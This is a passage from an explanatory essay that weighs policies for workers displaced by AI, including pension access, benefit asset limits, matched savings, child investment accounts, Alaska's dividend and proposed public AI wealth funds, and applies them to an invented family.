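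The pause on mortgage payments was helped by house prices, which happened to rise by about a third in two years. Owners whose income never recovered could sell, repay everything they owed and keep some money. In a town where AI had cut both office jobs and house prices, a pause would leave some families with more debt on a house that had lost value. It also would not help renters.

### Easier access to pensions

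The same 2020 law let Americans affected by the pandemic withdraw up to $100,000 from retirement accounts without the 10 percent penalty. The invented family's $60,000 account would be worth $46,800 after tax and penalty, and waiving the penalty would add $6,000, or four months of cover. The family would still give up the same amount in retirement.

When Australia and Chile opened the accounts to nearly everyone, many people who had not lost income took money out. One way to prevent this is to keep the accounts closed until a crisis. *Addressing AI-Induced Labor Market Risks Through Enhanced Individual Capital Income*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper by Greenberg Gelbwaser, Kaplan and Lichtinger (2025), suggests that countries with high savings let people withdraw a portion, such as a third, only after the government announces a significant and prolonged rise in unemployment. For the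 family, a third of the account would be $17,600 after tax, enough for almost a year, and $40,000 would stay invested.

A national trigger could miss workers displaced by AI for the same reason that benefit extensions could. Greenberg Gelbwaser and colleagues also suggest using early warning signs, such as rising displacement in particular occupations, which would suit displacement by AI better. Officials would have to decide who belongs to an affected occupation, and they might exclude a bookkeeper whose job title is "office manager".

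### When benefits require people to spend their savings first

Savings don't affect unemployment insurance in the US, but they do affect many other benefits. Supplemental Security Income, which supports poor people who are old or disabled, allows a single person $2,000 in countable assets, a limit set in 1989. In Britain, Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, stops when savings exceed £16,000. Below that limit, the government deducts £4.35 a month for every £250 above £6,000.

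A British claimant with £10,000 in the bank loses about £70 a month in benefits. The deduction is equivalent to assuming a 21 percent annual return on savings above £6,000, which is more than any bank pays. A claimant with £17,000 gets no benefits until she has spent £1,000 of it.

Asset limits direct public money to people who have little else and make benefits cheaper, but they also take away the reward for saving. A low-paid worker who expects to need help someday has less reason to save, and Hubbard, Skinner and Zeldes argued that this explains much of why poorer American families save so little. The direct evidence is weaker. When US states relaxed the asset limits for cash welfare in the 1990s, Hurst and Ziliak found almost no change in the bank balances of single mothers.

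The rules also treat similar families differently. Universal Credit ignores a claimant's home and pension savings, so someone with £60,000 in a pension can qualify while someone with £20,000 in the bank can't. That encourages people to hold their wealth in the forms that are hardest to use after a layoff. Many displaced professionals would have too much in the bank to qualify at first and would become eligible only after spending down their savings.

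### Paying people to save

Matched saving programs add public or charitable money to what poor families save. In the best-known trial, in Tulsa, Oklahoma, researchers randomly chose about half of some 1,100 low-income workers for accounts that matched their deposits for three years. Including the match, a participant could save up to $6,750 to buy a home or $4,500 for other approved uses, such as education.

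Mills, Gale and colleagues found that after four years, homeownership among people who had been renting was 7 to 11 percentage points higher than in the control group, but their financial savings outside retirement accounts were $700 to $1,000 lower. Overall wealth hardly changed. Many participants also withdrew their deposits early for purposes that earned no match. The control group had caught up in homeownership by the tenth year.

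The Tulsa accounts weakened people's financial cushion because they helped them turn bank savings into down payments. In the first year of a later trial in Albuquerque and Los Angeles, participants' median liquid wealth rose by several hundred dollars and fewer of them fell behind on bills. Most matched savings programs have encouraged saving for homes and degrees, but a match could instead reward money that people keep for emergencies.

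Greenberg Gelbwaser and colleagues propose a national system of personal savings accounts that would serve as rainy-day funds for workers. The money would be invested so that workers also share in any rise in the return on capital. A government could make saving voluntary or compulsory, subsidize low earners and require people to refill their accounts after they return to work.

The proposal suits the self-employed particularly well. Switzerland offers them almost no unemployment insurance, and in Austria, where they can join voluntarily, only about 0.43 percent do.

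This is harder for employees on modest pay. If the clerk with a $42,000 salary saved 3 percent of it at a 4 percent return, she would have about $15,100 after ten years, enough to cover her $1,400 monthly gap for nearly 11 months. After three years she would have about $3,900, enough for less than three months. The deposits would take $105 a month, slightly more than the $100 she has left over now. Greenberg Gelbwaser and colleagues cite evidence that Israel's compulsory pension saving reduced spending among poorer households, and they prefer subsidizing low earners to forcing them to save. They also cite research finding that each dollar of compulsory saving displaced only about 30 cents of voluntary saving.

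One ranking of countries by average savings and social protection spending lists Slovakia, Lithuania, Estonia, South Korea and Australia as the countries that would gain most. It counts the United States as a high-savings country, but the US average is misleading because the richest tenth of American households hold most of the country's wealth.

### What the Harvard simulations cost

Greenberg Gelbwaser and colleagues did not estimate what their accounts would cost. They simulated the cost of the alternatives in rich countries, to show why governments might want people to have more savings. One simulation asks how much extra economic growth a government needs to pay for higher unemployment without a larger deficit:

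extra growth needed each year = rise in unemployment × benefit cost per point ÷ 10

The cost per point is the percentage of GDP that a country spends on unemployment benefits for each percentage point of unemployment. Multiplying this cost by the rise in unemployment and dividing by 10 gives the extra annual growth required over ten years. In Australia the cost is 0.2% of GDP, so a 12.5-point rise in unemployment requires 0.25 percentage points of extra growth a year. In the United States it is 0.04%, so the same rise requires 0.05 points a year.

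The US budget looks robust because American benefits are small. The families bear the rest of the cost, and the simulation doesn't count it.

The formula also seems too optimistic because it treats 1 percent more GDP as if it brought in extra revenue worth 1 percent of GDP. Governments in rich countries collect roughly a third of GDP, so if revenue grows in step with the economy, 1 percent more GDP brings in about a third of that, and the growth needed would be about three times as high. Greenberg Gelbwaser and colleagues report that no country would run short if AI added 1 percent a year to growth, even with unemployment 20 points higher. With the correction, Germany and Belgium, which have the highest cost per point, would need about 1.6 percent a year.

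A second simulation estimates the cost of paying $1,000 a month to all, half or a tenth of the workforce, and finds the burden heaviest in the poorer countries of the group. By a rough calculation, paying all of the United States' approximately 170 million workers would cost $2 trillion a year, close to 30 percent of federal spending, while paying a tenth of them would cost $200 billion. The government could not afford the larger sum without new taxes. It could afford the smaller one, but it would have to choose which workers to pay, which makes the payment more like unemployment insurance.

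### Accounts for children

Congress created Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for American children, in 2025. The Treasury deposits $1,000 for each US citizen child born from 2025 through 2028, and relatives and employers can add more. The money goes into index funds. The Associated Press' *Millions have signed up for Trump Accounts* (2026) reports that nobody can withdraw it until the child turns 18, and then only for purposes such as education, a business or a home.

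Nearly 70 million Trump Accounts existed on December 1, 2026, more than 60 million of them opened automatically, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Accounts* (2026). About 27 million held money, more than $9 billion in all, or around $330 each. But only about 1.7 million children, roughly a quarter of those eligible, had received the $1,000 grant, because a parent must first claim the account and then request the grant separately. Maine had the same problem with an earlier grant for newborns, which reached about 40 percent of children when parents had to sign up.

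The Treasury says that 86 percent of participants in Trump Accounts come from families earning less than $200,000 (Bramwell, 2026, *7 Million Trump Accounts Have Been Opened, Administration Says*). About the same share of all American households earn less than that, so the figure doesn't show that the accounts favor poorer children. In the first five days, 60 percent of family gifts were under $100 (Datoc, 2026, *Trump Accounts draw $125 million in contributions in first five days*).

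Supporters sometimes present accounts like these as a way for ordinary people to live partly on capital if AI lowers wages. The arithmetic doesn't support that:

$1,000 × 1.05¹⁸ ≈ $2,400

The $2,400 figure assumes a return of 5 percent a year after inflation; a 7 percent return would raise it to $3,400. At 18, the child could use the $2,400 to cover the invented family's monthly gap for about seven weeks. If she left it invested and drew 4 percent a year, she would get $96 annually. To replace $30,000 of yearly pay at that rate, she would need $750,000, which would have required a deposit of about $312,000 at birth.

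Family contributions affect the balance far more than the government's deposit does. Parents who put in the yearly maximum of $5,000 for 18 years would give their child about $141,000 at the same 5 percent return. The accounts could therefore widen the wealth gap among young adults, even though every child gets one. Money in a child's account also can't help parents through a layoff.

Connecticut's "baby bonds" go only to poorer children and need no application. The state sets aside $3,200 for each baby born since July 2023 whose birth was covered by Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. Recipients can claim the money between ages 18 and 30 for education, a home or business in the state, or retirement savings. At a 5 percent annual return, $3,200 becomes about $7,700 by age 18 and $13,800 by age 30. That is only a few months of pay, but it could cover a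 training course and the rent during it for a young person from a family with no wealth. Nobody can claim the money until 2041, so the effects are unknown.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund that invests part of the state's oil income. The payment doesn't depend on income or work, and children get it too. It was $3,284 in 2022, including a one-time energy payment, and $1,000 in 2025.

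Jones and Marinescu found that Alaska's dividend did not reduce employment, although critics of cash payments expect people to work less. They compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had followed the same path before the dividend began in 1982. The share of people in part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that some people cut their hours but that spending from the dividend created jobs for others. A payment large enough to live on might have a bigger effect on work.

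The Alaska Permanent Fund owns assets all over the world, so its investments do not depend much on the state's economy. Its dividend is less well protected because the state budget relies on oil. When oil revenue fell in 2016, the governor cut the payment by half to free up money for other spending. A family in an oil town could therefore lose a job and part of its dividend in the same year.

Even very large public funds have produced modest payments to individuals, if any. Alaska's fund holds more than $80 billion, over $100,000 for each resident, but most of what it pays out now goes to the state government. Norway's much larger fund invests only abroad and pays no dividends to individuals.

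### Public funds that own AI shares

Several proposals would give everyone a stake in AI through a public fund. In February 2025 President Trump ordered officials to plan a national sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, though the order wasn't about AI. In October 2025 the AI company Anthropic listed national funds with stakes in AI among ideas for responding to severe job market disruption. In August 2026 *A Piece of the Machine*, by the British member of parliament Byrne (2026), called for a National AI Dividend Fund.

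In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would hold a diversified mix of long-term assets, including investments in AI companies and the wider economy, according to The Decoder. Policymakers and AI companies would still have to work out how to pay for it. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most detailed plan in June 2026. His bill would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, paid in shares, on AI companies with more than $200 million in yearly sales, a threshold reported by Fortune (2026). Seven commissioners nominated by the president would vote those shares and could block decisions they thought harmful. His Senate office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5 percent yearly payout from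 the resulting $7 trillion fund would give everyone in America more than $1,000.

The arithmetic is correct, since 5 percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people. It is less certain that the companies could pay. Most of them pay out far less than 5 percent of their value in dividends, so the fund would have to make them pay more or sell shares every year. The senator's office also states that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but the yearly checks would still shrink, to about $515 if AI shares lost half their value.

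Stanciuc (2026) reports that 69% of Americans in a survey favored moving half of AI companies' stock to a public fund. Sanders told NPR that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was "not enthusiastic" about the bill.

Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, argues that the fund would give the government an incentive to make sure AI companies never fail. This is a serious risk because the government also decides how strictly to regulate them, although Sanders intends the fund's voting shares to have the opposite effect. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies may like a public stake because it insures them against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit.

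### Which policies fit which loss

The table applies some of these policies to the invented family, now with two children. The laid-off earner used to take home $3,000 a month, and unemployment benefits replace $1,000 of it for six months. In the first case, she is out of work for nine months and then returns to her old pay, which leaves the family $16,500 short. In the second, she finds a job quickly but earns $1,500 a month less for ten years, a shortfall of $180,000.

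| Policy | Share of a nine-month gap covered | Share of a ten-year fall in pay covered |
|---|---|---|
| Severance worth two months' pay | 36% | 3% |
| Three more months of benefits | 18% | None |
| Mortgage pause | 62%, repaid later | None in the end |
| Wage insurance on the US terms, if she is over 50 | None | 6% |
| $1,000 a year for each person | 24% | 22% |
| Child account | None | None |

A mortgage pause and severance help most with the short gap, and the pause costs the public little because the family repays it. Neither helps much with a permanent fall in pay. The wage insurance figure leaves out its main benefit, that people return to work sooner. A government could also pay it for longer, but covering half of this worker's loss for the full ten years would cost $90,000, and the evidence that wage insurance pays for itself comes from a version that lasted only two years.

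A yearly payment does best against the permanent loss because it never stops, but it is an expensive way to help a displaced worker because it goes to everyone. The $350 billion from Sanders's fund would come to $50,000 each if it were divided among only the roughly 7 million unemployed Americans. The advantages of paying everyone are that nobody has to prove why they lost a job, people who find work keep the money, and graduates who were never hired receive it too.

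Cash benefits and AI shares also pay out in different circumstances. An unemployment check depends on a person losing a job, whatever the cause, while a dividend from AI shares depends on AI companies doing well, whether or not the shareholder has lost anything.

If AI replaces many office workers, profits soar, and the fund's shares double, the fund pays everyone about $2,060 a year, continuing long after unemployment benefits would have run out. If the AI boom instead collapses and causes a recession, the payment falls to $515 just as layoffs spread, and families depend on unemployment benefits. Futurism criticizes OpenAI's proposal on these grounds, saying it would tie the public's welfare to the tech industry's booms and busts. Because OpenAI's version would also own companies outside AI, it would lose less than Sanders's in a crash and gain less if AI replaced most office work.

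A fund could also pay for benefits instead of sending everyone a check. The United States spends around a tenth of $350 billion on unemployment insurance in a normal year, so that sum would be enough for longer benefits and generous wage insurance for workers of every age. But if the government relied on AI shares to fund these benefits, it would run short in a crash, so it would still have to commit ordinary taxes to them and borrow when shares fell.
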